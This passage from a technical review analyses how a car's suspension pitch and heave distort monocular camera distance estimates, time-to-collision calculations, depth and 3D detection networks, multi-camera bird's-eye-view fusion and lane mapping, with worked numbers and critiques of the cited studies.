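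Heave causes much smaller errors. If the camera rises by 5 centimetres and the software still uses 1.4 metres, it calculates $30\times1.4/1.45=29.0$ metres. If the camera sinks by 5 centimetres, the result is 31.1 metres. Both errors are under 4%, and for a given change in height the percentage is the same at every distance.

*CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of 3D detectors at unfamiliar camera heights, derives a similar term. Its theorem gives a ground-based depth error of $f\Delta H/y$, which equals $Z\Delta H/H$, for a change in height $\Delta H$. The formula is right for a system that uses the wrong height, but the derivation seems to contain a slip. It gives the model the new height but leaves out the resulting shift in the image. With the shift included, the two effects cancel exactly, and a model with the correct height and contact point gets the correct distance.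 The overestimates that the study also found in simulation therefore need another explanation, possibly a misplaced contact point.

The Mobileye application by Stein and colleagues lists three main sources of error in the flat-ground method: the position of the car's bottom edge, the position of the horizon, and a road that is not flat. With the example camera, a one-pixel error in either position changes the estimated distance to a car 30 metres away by about 0.6 metres. Half a degree of pitch shifts the image by about nine pixels, so a detector would have to misplace the car's bottom edge by about that much to cause as large an error.

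The shape of the road can cause distance errors as large as those from pitch. If a car is 30 metres ahead and a slope of only 1% raises the road surface there 30 centimetres above the flat-ground plane, the calculated distance is 38 metres. Measuring the body's pitch perfectly would not remove this error, because the body has not moved.

The system also has to obtain the camera height and the horizon level. *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* calculates the horizon from the lane boundaries and the camera height from a known lane width. If the body pitches after a system has set these values, the distance estimate will be wrong until the system updates them.

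### Distance from the size of the car

A car's width gives a distance that does not depend on the road. An object $W$ metres wide fills $w=fW/Z$ pixels, so

$$Z=\frac{fW}{w}$$

When the camera pitches, the car's image moves up or down but hardly changes width. In an ideal pinhole camera, 3 degrees of pitch widens the image by 0.14%, which causes an error of 4 centimetres at 30 metres if distance is estimated from width.

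The software needs to know the vehicle's width, $W$. According to *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography*, widths differ by more than 400 millimetres between a compact car and a full-size SUV. If two vehicles are 30 metres away, a system that assumes every vehicle is 1.8 metres wide would place a 2-metre-wide one at 27 metres and a 1.6-metre-wide one at 34, errors of 10 to 12%. The flat-ground method has a larger error at that distance once the pitch error exceeds roughly 0.3 degrees. *Robust Inter-Vehicle Distance Estimation Method Based on Monocular Vision* lists sensitivity to vehicle type and to camera angle among the problems of existing methods.

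Stein and colleagues combine the two approaches:

1. In each frame, the software estimates the distance from the contact point and uses it to work out the car's real width, $W=wH/y$.
2. A Kalman filter smooths these widths over many frames.
3. The software divides the smoothed width by the width in the newest image to get the distance, $Z=fW/w$.

They argue that smoothing the distance directly would make little sense, because a car's distance really does change while its width stays the same. For pedestrians they use height, since a person's width changes when the person turns around. Pitch still enters through $y$, but the filter spreads its effect over many frames, and the final step uses only the width.

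The method cannot smooth away a constant error, such as the tilt caused by a load in the boot, which lasts the whole journey. With the 0.6-degree tilt from the table, a 1.7-metre-wide car at 30 metres seems to be 1.4 metres wide. Even rocking equally up and down leaves a small bias, because nose-down errors are larger: the average of 25.3 and 36.9 metres is 31.1 metres, not 30. The filter adjusts its width estimate quickly at first but only very slowly after a few seconds of tracking, so a bump just after a car comes into view should do more harm than the same bump ten seconds later. The application gives no measured accuracy. It is evidence that engineers knew of the problem and had a plausible solution, but it provides little evidence of how well that solution worked on bumpy roads.

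Licence plates have a standard size, which removes most of the uncertainty about $W$. The licence-plate paper uses the height of the characters, 63 to 72 millimetres depending on the US state, and reports an average error of 2.3% at 10 metres and 2.8% at 20. The method's main weakness is range, because a 72-millimetre character at 30 metres would be under three pixels tall in the example camera.

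### How much pitch affects size-based ranging

The figure of more than 10% error at moderate pitch, mentioned earlier, comes from the licence-plate paper's description of a 2021 study by Liu, Zhang and Hou. Elsewhere, the paper cites the same study for errors above 3.5% at 3 degrees in methods based on plate width. The two figures could both be correct if they refer to different angles or methods, but the paper does not explain the difference. Because the 10% figure is second-hand, it should not count as a measurement.

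The paper's numbers also conflict. Its formula predicts that 3 degrees of pitch changes a distance estimated from character height by 0.14%. In its bench test, with a plate fixed 10 metres from a tilting camera, the uncorrected error rose from 2.3% with no tilt to 9.8% at 3 degrees and 11.2% at 5 degrees. Correcting for the tilt reportedly reduced the 3-degree error to 1.9%. But a 0.14% correction cannot remove nearly eight percentage points of error, so something other than the stated formula must have produced the error, the improvement or both. Lens distortion away from the centre of the image is one possible cause. The paper also attributes the 9.8% to plate-width methods in one place and to its own geometric method in another.

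The paper's claim that a pitch of 2 degrees causes errors above 10% in the flat-ground method is sounder. For a camera 1.4 metres above the ground, the formula gives errors that large for anything more than about 4 metres away. At ordinary following distances the error is much larger. A 2-degree pitch changes the estimated distance of an object 30 metres away to 17 or 119 metres, depending on the direction of the pitch.

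### Closing speed and time to collision

A collision warning needs the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. The simplest way to get the closing speed is to see how much the distance changes between frames. A constant distance error does little harm to this calculation, but a changing one looks like motion. If the camera pitches at a rate $\omega$, in radians per second, the false closing speed is about

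$$v_{\text{false}}\approx\frac{Z^2\omega}{H}$$

If a vehicle's nose rises at 1 degree per second while the car ahead stays 30 metres away, the software wrongly calculates a closing speed of 11 metres per second and predicts a collision in 2.7 seconds.

A falling nose has the opposite effect. Suppose the gap is really closing at 15 metres per second and the collision is 2 seconds away. If the nose is falling at 1 degree per second, the apparent closing speed drops to about 4 metres per second and the calculated time to collision rises to nearly 8 seconds, well above the 2.4-second limit for a warning.

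One degree per second is a slow pitch rate. Weber and Kanarachos measured up to 0.5 radians per second, almost 30 times as fast, in real drives over bumps 8 to 12 centimetres high at 19 to 31 km/h. At that rate, the formula gives a false closing speed of over 300 metres per second for an object 30 metres away. Any sensible system would filter out or smooth such a value. Slower pitching is harder to handle because it can produce a false speed that a real car could have.

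Averaging over a complete sway of the body removes much of the false speed, because the pitch returns to where it started. In the example car, a sway takes about 0.8 seconds, and waiting that long could delay a collision warning. Stein and colleagues cite a 1992 Daimler-Benz study which estimated that an extra half second of warning would prevent about 60% of rear-end collisions, and an extra second about 90%. The estimate is old and concerns human drivers, but it suggests how much a 0.8-second delay could matter.

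Image size offers a way round the problem. Width in the image is inversely proportional to distance, so if a car's image grows from $w_1$ to $w_2$ pixels in a time $\Delta t$, at constant closing speed,

$$\text{time to collision}=\frac{\Delta t}{w_2/w_1-1}$$

The result does not depend on camera height, pitch or the car's true width. In *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, Dagan, Mano and colleagues used this kind of reasoning for a highway warning system that computes the time to contact directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image.

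The drawback is that the method depends on small changes in width. When a 1.7-metre-wide car is 30 metres away and closing at 15 metres per second, its image widens by only one pixel, from 60 to 61, between one frame and the next. Over 0.2 seconds it widens by almost seven pixels, and the true time to collision at the end is 1.8 seconds. If the detector draws the final box one pixel too narrow, the estimate is 2.1 seconds.

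## How depth and 3D detection networks respond to a changed camera pose

The flat-ground method's error can be calculated from the pitch angle because the method uses an explicit formula. A depth-estimation network instead learns whatever image patterns predict distance during training, so how much body motion harms its estimates depends on which patterns it learned. Researchers have mostly studied this by altering images and checking how the network's output changes.

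### Position or size

*How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) reports one of the clearest tests, run on MonoDepth, a 2017 network that estimates depth at every pixel of a single image. The copy they tested had been trained on KITTI, driving recordings from a car with a rigidly mounted camera and a laser scanner.

Van Dijk and de Croon expected two cues to matter in such images: how far below the horizon an object meets the ground, and how large the object appears. These are the inputs to the two distance formulas in the previous section. The cues agree in ordinary photographs, so testing on those cannot show which one the network uses. They therefore pasted cars from some KITTI images into others, where the lane was free. A car at three times its original distance should shrink to a third of its size, and its tyres should sit a third as far below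 the horizon. They changed both size and position in this way in one set of images, only position in a second, and only size in a third.

When both the position and the size of a car in the image changed, MonoDepth's distance estimates stayed close to the correct values. When only the position changed, the estimates still followed the change but were slightly too high and more scattered. When only the size changed, the estimates stayed the same, even when the car shrank to a third of its size, as long as its tyres stayed on the same image row.

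This matters for a pitching car because size is the cue that pitch barely affects. A network that ignores it gives up that protection.

Further tests showed that MonoDepth relies heavily on the line where an object meets the road. It failed to detect a fridge or a dog pasted into the image, neither of which appeared in its training images, until the experimenters added a dark shadow underneath. It did detect a plain black triangle, and seemed to use the triangle's lowest point to estimate its distance.

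### How much of a pitch change the network registers

A network that estimates depth from an object's vertical position in the image needs the horizon level. It could use a fixed level or estimate the level from each image. Van Dijk and de Croon tested which MonoDepth does by measuring the horizon level implied by its depth maps.

MonoDepth outputs disparity, which is inversely proportional to distance. On a flat road, disparity increases linearly with the number of rows below the horizon. Fitting a line to the disparities of the road pixels and extending it to zero disparity, or infinite distance, gives the horizon implied by the depth map. If the movement of this horizon is plotted against the true movement, a slope of 1 would mean that the network registers pitch completely, and a slope of 0 would mean that the implied horizon stays fixed.

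On 1,892 unmodified KITTI images, with the true horizon measured by laser scanner, the slope was 0.60. The car's pitch and heave and the road's gradient moved the horizon in these images by up to about 10 pixels either way. This is some of the most direct evidence available on real suspension motion, but it is noisy (the correlation was only 0.50), and errors in the laser measurement would reduce the slope.

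In a second test, which did not use the laser, Van Dijk and de Croon cropped each image at seven heights, up to 30 pixels above or below centre, to imitate a pitch of 2 to 3 degrees either way. They then compared the depth map's horizon in each crop with that in the central one. The slope was 0.71, and the correlation of 0.92 was much stronger than in the first test. The estimated distances to obstacles also changed with the simulated pitch. A similar test with tilted crops showed that MonoDepth also detected roll but again underestimated it.

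So the network does better than software with a stored angle, and worse than software that measures its pitch correctly. At the bottom of the example bump's 2.2-degree nose-down swing, the flat-ground formula placed a car 30 metres away at 170 metres. A rough calculation puts the same car at 39 to 45 metres if a network leaves 29 to 40% of the pitch uncorrected and obstacle distances follow the road surface in its depth map. In the hard braking example, the car would appear at 36 to 39 metres instead of 68. These errors are still large, but much smaller than those in the earlier table.

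### Newer depth networks

Van Dijk and de Croon warned that they had tested only one network, trained on one dataset. Later papers sometimes omit this caveat. *GVDepth* (Koledić, Petrović and colleagues, 2024), for example, cites the experiment as showing that models in general disregard object size.

Their own results are more mixed. They trained one network to predict vertical image positions, which they converted into depth using the camera's known height and pitch. They trained a second network and rescaled its output only for focal length, and they treat this one as working from object size. They trained each network on one driving dataset and tested it on others, which had cameras at different heights. The position-based network usually did better. When trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, it had an average error of 8.3%, compared with 18.2% for the other network. But when both were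 trained on DDAD and tested on KITTI, the position-based network did worse, with an error of 22.2% compared with 12.5%.

Koledić and colleagues also compared the networks' errors by how far the real road departed from the plane implied by the stored camera parameters. Body pitch and slopes both cause such a departure. They expected the position-based network's error to rise more, but the error of both networks rose in a similar pattern. They conclude that the position-based network can adapt to uneven ground. Another possible explanation is that the "size-based" network also uses vertical position, which rescaling for focal length does not prevent. In either case, designing a network to work from size does not by itself make it immune to pitch.

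In the closest recent test of widely used networks, *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied camera roll. They rotated images from five datasets, including KITTI, and measured the average relative depth error. For Depth Anything V2, a large general-purpose depth network, the error rose from 9.6% on level images to 10.9% with rolls of 0 to 15 degrees. They attribute the weakness to training photographs, nearly all of which are taken with the camera level. A car leaning on its suspension rolls by a few degrees at most, so the effect in driving is probably smaller.

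Training can reduce the problem. Tang and colleagues gave the network extra tasks whose answers do not change when the image turns, such as judging whether an object is partly hidden. With these, the error rose only from 9.9% to 10.3%. In an older indoor study, *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation of Untextured Indoor Rotated Scenes* (2021), a network trained on level images made larger errors as the camera pitched further, while networks whose training included pitched images kept a nearly constant error. This suggests that MonoDepth corrects only partially for pitch because the range of pitch in KITTI is narrow, not because such networks have a fixed limit.

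Repeats of the full pitch test on current driving networks are hard to find. *Gamma-from-Mono* (2025) describes a network that estimates geometry relative to the road, and tests it on synthetic rotations that were absent from training. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the idea behind the pasted cars to models that answer questions about images in words. It sets apparent size against vertical position in rendered scenes and real photographs, but does not study a moving car. *DepthCues* (2024) reports that newer large vision models capture depth cues, including perspective, better than older ones. That is a reason to expect them to handle pitch better, but it is not a measurement of how well they do.

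### Right in the image, wrong on the road

Monocular 3D detectors locate objects rather than estimate depth for every pixel, but they face the same ambiguity as depth networks. A car that appears higher in the image may be farther away, or the camera may have dipped. Zhou, He and colleagues (2021), in *Monocular 3D Object Detection*, measured the effect of treating the camera pose as constant in these detectors.

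The paper tests published detectors on KITTI validation images, each warped as if the camera had pitched and rolled by random angles drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It gives no unit for the angles, but only degrees make sense. The reference boxes were moved to match the warped images. The table shows AP for cars of moderate difficulty at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Bird's-eye AP compares the boxes' outlines as seen from above, so it ignores errors in height.

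| Detector | 3D AP | Bird's-eye AP | 2D AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3D-RPN | 50.53 → 31.08 | 53.64 → 38.55 | 93.11 → 93.14 |
| SMOKE | 72.80 → 35.09 | 82.92 → 44.15 | 99.05 → 98.12 |
| D4LCN | 45.60 → 29.22 | 51.68 → 43.45 | 89.10 → 76.64 |
| Kinematic3D | 39.47 → 16.95 | 44.65 → 36.70 | 86.30 → 55.13 |
| MonoEF (their method) | 72.83 → 70.86 | 82.80 → 74.76 | 99.19 → 99.15 |

When the camera pose changed, SMOKE lost half its 3D AP but less than one point of 2D AP. Its 2D boxes were still accurate, but its estimates of the cars' 3D positions were wrong, so a team monitoring only 2D scores would have missed the error.

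The contrast does not hold for every network, though, as D4LCN lost 12 points of 2D AP and Kinematic3D lost 31. Kinematic3D uses motion between video frames. If every frame received its own random tilt, successive frames would have jumped relative to one another, which might explain the loss. Weber and Kanarachos measured a peak pitch rate equivalent to about one degree per frame at 30 frames per second, so such jumps do happen over bumps, but not in every frame of a drive.

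Kinematic3D lost 23 points of 3D AP but only 8 of bird's-eye AP, so many of its boxes must have been at roughly the right spot on the road but at the wrong height. One degree of pitch shifts a point 30 metres away by 52 centimetres relative to the camera's axis. Two otherwise identical boxes, each 1.5 metres tall and offset vertically by this much, have an IoU of 0.48 and fail the 0.5 threshold. This height error would matter little for emergency braking. SMOKE's bird's-eye AP fell by 39 points, which is more dangerous because it reflects errors in the car's position on the road.

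SMOKE's starting score looks too high, however. SMOKE is 22 points ahead of M3D-RPN on the validation images, but the two score almost the same (9.76 and 9.71) on KITTI's separate test set, at a stricter IoU threshold of 0.7. The published SMOKE model may have trained on some of the validation images, which would have inflated its starting score and exaggerated its fall. M3D-RPN's fall of 38% may be a better guide to the typical loss of accuracy.

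The disturbance was also severe, with a typical pitch of one degree. The rough calculation for ISO 8608 gave that value for class E surfaces, or enduro tracks, and 0.12 degrees for normal pavement. The table's results therefore apply to a car that is always crossing bumps or braking. The detectors also date from 2019 and 2020.

### Correcting the view from the horizon and vanishing point

Zhou and colleagues built their remedy, MonoEF, on top of SMOKE. It estimates the camera's tilt from the image itself. The edges of a straight, flat road appear to meet at a vanishing point on the horizon. If the camera pitches, this point moves up or down (by about 19 pixels per degree with the example camera), and if the camera rolls, the horizon tilts. The method then works as follows:

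1. A shared network turns the image into a feature map, a grid of numbers that describes edges, textures and shapes.
2. A side branch predicts the horizon and vanishing point from the feature map, and a fixed calculation converts them into pitch and roll.
3. A further network changes the feature map into what a level camera would have produced. It shifts the geometry and leaves texture and lighting alone.
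4. The detector finds 3D boxes in this level view.
5. The software rotates the boxes back by the estimated pitch and roll, which gives their positions relative to the real, tilted camera.

On the warped images, MonoEF lost only 2 points of 3D AP for "moderate" cars, while SMOKE lost 38. For "hard" cars, which are smaller or partly hidden, MonoEF lost 8 points. KITTI's detection images come without a record of camera pose, so MonoEF was presumably trained on artificially warped images too. If so, the test conditions resembled its training, which would favor it.

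Gains on real motion are smaller. KITTI's odometry sequences are continuous drives with recorded vehicle pose. When Zhou and colleagues trained on ten of these sequences and tested on another, the correction raised 3D AP from 23.46 to 26.06. They report a larger gain, from 34.98 to 41.78, but in that case the network was trained and tested on the same sequence. The sequences have no 3D labels, so the reference boxes came from a laser-based detector, whose mistakes are scored as errors by the camera network.

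The gap between 38 points and 3 has several possible explanations. The car tilts much less on the real roads in KITTI than the artificial warps simulated, so there was less to recover. Zhou and colleagues add that the starting pose differs between sequences, which interferes with the branch that estimates the tilt. A hill ahead also moves the vanishing point even when the car is level, and a single image is not enough to fully distinguish this from tilt. The published results do not split the real frames by measured pitch, so they do not show whether the gains come from frames where the body was moving. On nuScenes, another real driving dataset, the average position error for cars fell from 0.73 to 0.56 metres, but it is also unclear whether that improvement comes from frames where the body was moving.

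*Object-Scene-Camera Decomposition and Recomposition for Data-Efficient Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) re-renders training scenes with altered camera pitch and roll to keep a detector's estimates from depending on one pose. *RECO* (2026) tests recent detectors under pitch and roll disturbances, but on roadside cameras. It claims markedly better robustness than the earlier BEVHeight++ detector, though for cyclists under combined pitch and roll it scores 26.8 against 26.5 at the middle of three difficulty levels, which is hardly a difference. Roadside cameras have no suspension, so these scores are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on a car.

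### Cameras at a different height

Zhou and colleagues rotated the camera without changing its height, whereas Kumar and colleagues, in their 2025 study CHARM3R, changed its height without rotating it. Using images from the CARLA driving simulator, they trained detectors at the height of a car's camera and tested them with the camera up to 0.70 metres lower or 0.76 metres higher. These changes represent mounting the camera on a different vehicle, from a small robot to a truck, and are about ten times larger than the height changes caused by suspension motion.

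For GUP Net, a 3D detector from 2021, 3D AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7 fell from 53.82 to 9.46 with the lower camera and 7.23 with the higher one. DEVIANT, a 2022 detector, fell from 50.18 to 8.63 and 6.25 at the same threshold. These drops look larger because the threshold is strict. At 0.5, GUP Net's AP fell from 76.47 to about 41 with either camera.

To find the cause, Kumar and colleagues replaced parts of GUP Net's output with the true values. True object sizes made almost no difference. True depth raised the scores to 34.82 and 39.03, far more than any other single correction, and they correctly conclude that depth is the biggest source of error. But true depth also raised the score at the original height to 69.99, leaving a gap of more than 30 points. For the higher camera, the gap nearly closed only when the sideways and vertical positions were also correct (80.70, against 82.36 at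 the original height).

### Why averaging two depth estimates helps

CHARM3R addresses this by estimating depth in two ways and averaging the results. One estimate comes directly from the network, as in GUP Net. The other comes from the flat-ground formula, which uses the true camera height and the network's estimate of where the centre of the car's underside appears in the image.

In the simulations, the two estimates erred in opposite directions. With the camera 0.76 metres higher, the direct estimate was on average 0.63 metres too short and the ground-based one 0.55 metres too long. With the camera lower, the direct estimate was too long and the ground-based one too short. Averaging the two inside the network nearly cancelled the mean error and raised GUP Net's 3D AP from 9.46 to 19.45 for the lower camera and from 7.23 to 27.33 for the higher one. A detector trained at the test height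 still did much better, scoring 70.96 and 62.25. When the network learned the weights of the average, it scored 8.25 and 9.53, no real improvement over GUP Net, because the weights fitted the training height.

Kumar and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the ground-based estimate errs. The slip described in the previous section, which leaves out the shift of the contact point in the image, is not a small one. If $H$ is the original camera height, $\Delta H$ the change and $z$ the true distance, the full estimate on a flat road is

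$$\hat z=\frac{H+\Delta H}{H/z+\Delta H/z}=z$$

The theorem omits $\Delta H/z$ from the denominator on the grounds that the height change is small compared with the distance, but it keeps $H/z$, which is small for the same reason. For a camera about 1.5 metres high and a height change of 0.76 metres, the omitted term is about half the size of the one kept.

The measurements do not fit the theorem either. The theorem's formula predicts an overestimate of about 10 metres for a car 20 metres away, whereas the ground-based network overestimated by 0.55 metres on average. A much smaller effect must be responsible, and a misplaced contact point is a good candidate. The network estimates that point from the 2D box using a correction learned at one camera height, which may not hold when a higher camera views the car from a steeper angle. With the example camera used earlier, an error of one row changes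 the distance at 30 metres by 0.6 metres. The averaging may still be useful, but it is based on a pattern observed in one simulator, not on a proof. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection*, Kumar's 2025 dissertation, repeats the claim of a mathematical analysis.

Kumar and colleagues explain the direct estimate's error by assuming that networks read depth from image position. They cite van Dijk and de Croon as proof that all depth estimators do this, but that study tested only one network, MonoDepth, so it cannot prove a claim about all of them. If a detector relied only on the image row where a car meets the road, raising the camera by 0.76 metres would make it place a car at 13 metres instead of 20. GUP Net's average error was less than a tenth of that. GUP Net bases part of its depth estimate on an object's height in the image, so it probably depends much less on vertical position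 than MonoDepth did. If so, it should also cope better with pitch, but CHARM3R did not test pitch.

In a trial on real images, GUP Net was trained on nuScenes, with a camera 1.51 metres above the ground, and tested on images from a campus robot whose camera sat at 0.75 metres. Its 3D AP for cars at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.02, and averaging raised it to 0.30. Both scores are close to zero, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the many other differences between the two datasets.

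The simulated data change the camera height in steps of 7.6 centimetres, which is close to the heave over a large bump, but the result tables cover only the extremes. The earlier flat-ground example gives a rough idea of the effect of heave. In that example, an unregistered camera rise of 5 centimetres made a car at 30 metres appear about a metre too close. For a car 4 metres long, this error reduces the 3D IoU to 0.6, which counts as a miss at a threshold of 0.7 and as a correct detection at 0.5. Heave could therefore noticeably lower a detector's score through distance errors of about 3%, which would make little difference to when the automated vehicle brakes.

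## Networks that merge cameras, find lanes or steer

The detectors in the previous section each use one camera. A BEV network merges images from several, so it also needs the cameras' relative positions and orientations, which usually come from the extrinsic parameters.

### From image to map

A BEV network's map is a grid of cells around the car, and the network has to work out which part of which image belongs in each cell. Some networks start from the image: they estimate a depth for each pixel and place the pixel's features at that distance. BEVFormer, a widely used network from 2022, starts from the map. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NCGR*, describe the procedure, which they set out to make more robust:

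1. The network places four reference points, at different heights, in each cell of a 200 × 200 grid.
2. It projects each point into the camera images. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the point's position relative to the car, $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$ are the camera's extrinsic parameters and $K$ its intrinsic ones, then $\mathbf{u}=K(R\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{t})$ and the pixel lies at $(u_x/u_z,\;u_y/u_z)$.
3. It collects image features at a few learned offsets around that pixel and adds them to the cell.

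With the example camera, an error of 3 degrees in $R$ moves the projected point by about 56 pixels. The network samples features only near the projected pixel, at learned offsets, so a large error fills the cell with features from the wrong part of the scene.

*BEVSegFormer* (2022) learns the relation between image and map during training instead of using extrinsic parameters in this step. The learned relation still depends on the camera poses in the training data, so omitting the parameters does not in itself prevent errors caused by pitch.

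### A pitching body and a displaced camera

When the body pitches, every camera turns with it and the road tilts relative to the car. $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$ stay correct because they describe where a camera sits on the car. A knock or a loose bracket that shifts one camera makes its $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$ wrong, but doesn't tilt the road relative to the car.

The example bump tilts the car 2.2 degrees nose-down. Measured from the tilted body, a car 30 metres ahead is 1.15 metres higher than usual but only 2 centimetres nearer. A network that estimated its depth correctly would therefore put it in almost the right place on the map. The tilt causes harm if the network relies on the road being at a fixed height, or estimates depth from the image row as MonoDepth does. The front and rear cameras then produce opposite errors. The flat-ground formula puts the car ahead at 170 metres, and a car 30 metres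 behind, seen by a rear camera at the same height, at 16 metres.

A displaced camera disagrees with its neighbours. If it points 3 degrees too far to one side, it places an object 30 metres away about 1.6 metres from its true position, while the next camera still places it correctly. Where the two views overlap, one car can appear twice. Body pitch does not break the alignment between cameras in this way. (A sprung truck cab is a mixed case: its cameras stay aligned with one another, but their stored positions relative to the chassis are wrong.)

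Most robustness tests imitate the displaced camera, probably because it is easy to add random errors to $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$ and leave the images unchanged. Imitating a pitching car would require keeping the stored $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$ and changing all the images together. When the images are unchanged, the horizon stays at the same level, so the test omits the cue that pitch disturbs most.

### What wrong extrinsic parameters cost

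Pan and colleagues ran the easy kind of test, but were unusually thorough. They used nuScenes, whose cars carry six cameras, and altered each chosen camera separately, changing its roll, pitch and yaw (turning left or right) and its position by up to 10 centimetres per axis. In the dynamic tests, they drew new random angles for every sample, up to a limit in either direction that they set between 3 and 15 degrees. In the static tests, they kept every angle at the limit.

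The table shows mean average precision (mAP), the AP averaged over object classes, with errors in all the cameras except the front one. In nuScenes, a detection is correct if its centre is close enough to the object's centre, measured along the ground, so errors in height do not affect mAP. CAPE is a detector that describes positions relative to each camera, so it depends less on exact extrinsic parameters. NCGR is BEVFormer with a correction added.

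| Bound on each angle | BEVFormer, dynamic | CAPE, dynamic | NCGR, dynamic | BEVFormer, static | CAPE, static | NCGR, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.417 | 0.447 | 0.415 | 0.417 | 0.447 | 0.415 |
| 3° | 0.368 | 0.398 | 0.377 | 0.292 | 0.338 | 0.308 |
| 6° | 0.280 | 0.329 | 0.323 | 0.163 | 0.228 | 0.247 |
| 9° | 0.205 | 0.276 | 0.290 | 0.077 | 0.160 | 0.222 |
| 12° | 0.149 | 0.234 | 0.271 | 0.042 | 0.119 | 0.193 |
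| 15° | 0.113 | 0.202 | 0.256 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.159 |

Static errors lower the score more than dynamic errors with the same nominal angle, mostly because they are larger on average. A random angle with a bound of 6 degrees averages 3 degrees, and BEVFormer's dynamic score at 6 degrees (0.280) is close to its static score at 3 degrees (0.292). Its dynamic score at 12 degrees is likewise close to its static score at 6 degrees.

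The errors in the dynamic 3-degree row, which average 1.5 degrees per axis, are the closest in size to suspension motion. BEVFormer loses 12% of its mAP there, CAPE 11% and NCGR 9%. CAPE still scores highest, as it does in all the 3-degree tests, including those with fewer disturbed cameras. NCGR takes a clear lead only at errors that no healthy suspension would cause. Even the 3-degree results are probably a poor guide to the effect of a bump, because the errors include yaw, which moves objects sideways on the map and which the suspension hardly produces.

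### How the NCGR correction works

For each map cell and camera, a small network predicts how far to shift the projected point in the image before BEVFormer collects features around it. A second network gives each camera a value between 0 and 1 that scales the shift. During training, Pan and colleagues add random errors of up to 15 degrees to the camera parameters and teach the network to produce the same map as it does with the correct ones. The correction adds 6% to the processing time.

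The scaling value comes from the camera's image, which is the same whether or not the stored parameters are wrong, so the value cannot show which cameras have errors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it mainly reflects the range of errors seen in training. The predicted shift is based on more information, because the later layers of the network already combine data from several cameras.

The correction reduces the geometric error only slightly. Across 600 frames with the 15-degree bound, the projected points were on average 255 pixels from their correct positions. Only the last of the six layers clearly reduced this distance, to 244 pixels. The shift is also limited to a tenth of the image's width or height, which would prevent a full correction.

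Much of the improvement probably comes from training with errors. When Pan and colleagues switched off the corrective shift in the trained network, mAP in the dynamic 15-degree test fell from 0.256 to 0.189, which still preserved roughly half of the gain over BEVFormer's 0.113. BEVFormer and CAPE were trained in the standard way, and the comparison would have been fairer if they had been trained with the same random errors.

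Varying camera angles during training has also helped in other work. *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View* (2023) reports that varying the pitch made a detector trained on nuScenes perform much better on Lyft's recordings. The paper suggests this is because the cameras in the two datasets sit at different heights, so this result too is evidence about transfer between cars rather than about the motion of a car's body.

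### Burst tyres and roadside cameras

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust BEV 3D Object Detection for Vehicles with Tire Blow-Out*, study tyre blow-outs, which physically move the car body. They argue that vibration from the burst weakens as it travels through the car, so they give each camera its own random error, larger near the failed tyre. They set the typical rotation at 0.005 radians (0.3 degrees) in one dataset and 0.02 radians (1.1 degrees) in a second, which represents an almost flat tyre. Their method collects features from a wider area for the cameras most affected. Its nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed, fell from 0.439 on the first dataset to 0.431 on the second. BEVFormer scored slightly higher than their method on the first, but its score dropped severely on the second.

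A flat tyre also lowers one corner of the car, which tilts all the cameras together without changing their positions on the body. The simulation does not include this tilt. It may represent how the camera mounts shake just after the burst, but Yang and colleagues assumed their noise model rather than measuring it.

*RECO* uses roadside cameras, but in one respect it is closer to the suspension problem, because its stored angles relate the camera to the road, and body pitch disturbs that relation in a car. The detectors were trained with small yaw errors and then tested with random pitch and roll errors centred on 1 (presumably in degrees). For the easiest cars, RECO's AP was 65.3 with pitch errors, 62.4 with roll errors and 58.8 with both, compared with 53.2, 52.3 and 51.1 for BEVHeight, an earlier roadside detector. *RECO* also reports that rotation matters most for distant objects and a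 shift in camera position for near ones, as the flat-ground formula predicts. But a roadside camera normally stands much higher than a car's, so the same tilt causes a smaller distance error.

### Lanes that converge or spread

Software that steers by lane markings usually needs their positions as seen from above. The traditional method, inverse perspective mapping, applies the flat-ground calculation to a whole line, projecting each marking from the image onto a flat road. *Real time Detection of Lane Markers in Urban Streets* (2014) gives a common version, which uses the camera's pitch, yaw and height and assumes no roll.

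Suppose a lane line runs parallel to the car, $X$ metres to one side, and the nose tips up by a small angle $d$ that the software does not know about. A point on the line at distance $Z$ then appears at distance $Z'$ and sideways position $X'$, where

$$Z'=\frac{Z}{1+Zd/H},\qquad X'=\frac{X}{1+Zd/H}=X\left(1-\frac{Z'd}{H}\right)$$

$X'$ shrinks steadily as $Z'$ grows, so the line stays straight but leans inwards, and the lines on either side of the car converge. If the nose tips down, $d$ is negative and the lines spread apart.

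With the camera at 1.4 metres, half a degree of nose-up pitch makes a 3.5-metre lane look 2.8 metres wide at 30 metres. Half a degree of nose-down pitch makes it look 4.2 metres wide, and the 1.5-degree dive under hard braking makes it look 5.5 metres wide.

On a straight road this may do little harm, because if the car is in the middle of its lane, both lines lean by the same amount and the centre of the lane does not move. Bends are more of a problem, because a line's sideways displacement on a gentle bend grows with the square of its distance. By the same substitution, half a degree of nose-up pitch makes the bend look 23% tighter at 30 metres, and half a degree of nose-down pitch makes it look 16% gentler.

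*Online Monocular Lane Mapping Using Catmull-Rom Spline* (2023) lists vehicle vibration and changes in road height as causes of this distortion. The survey *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024) warns that when lane lines falsely appear to converge or spread on hills, planning software could choose the wrong action. The error on hills occurs where the gradient changes. On a long, steady slope, the car tilts with the road and the projection remains valid.

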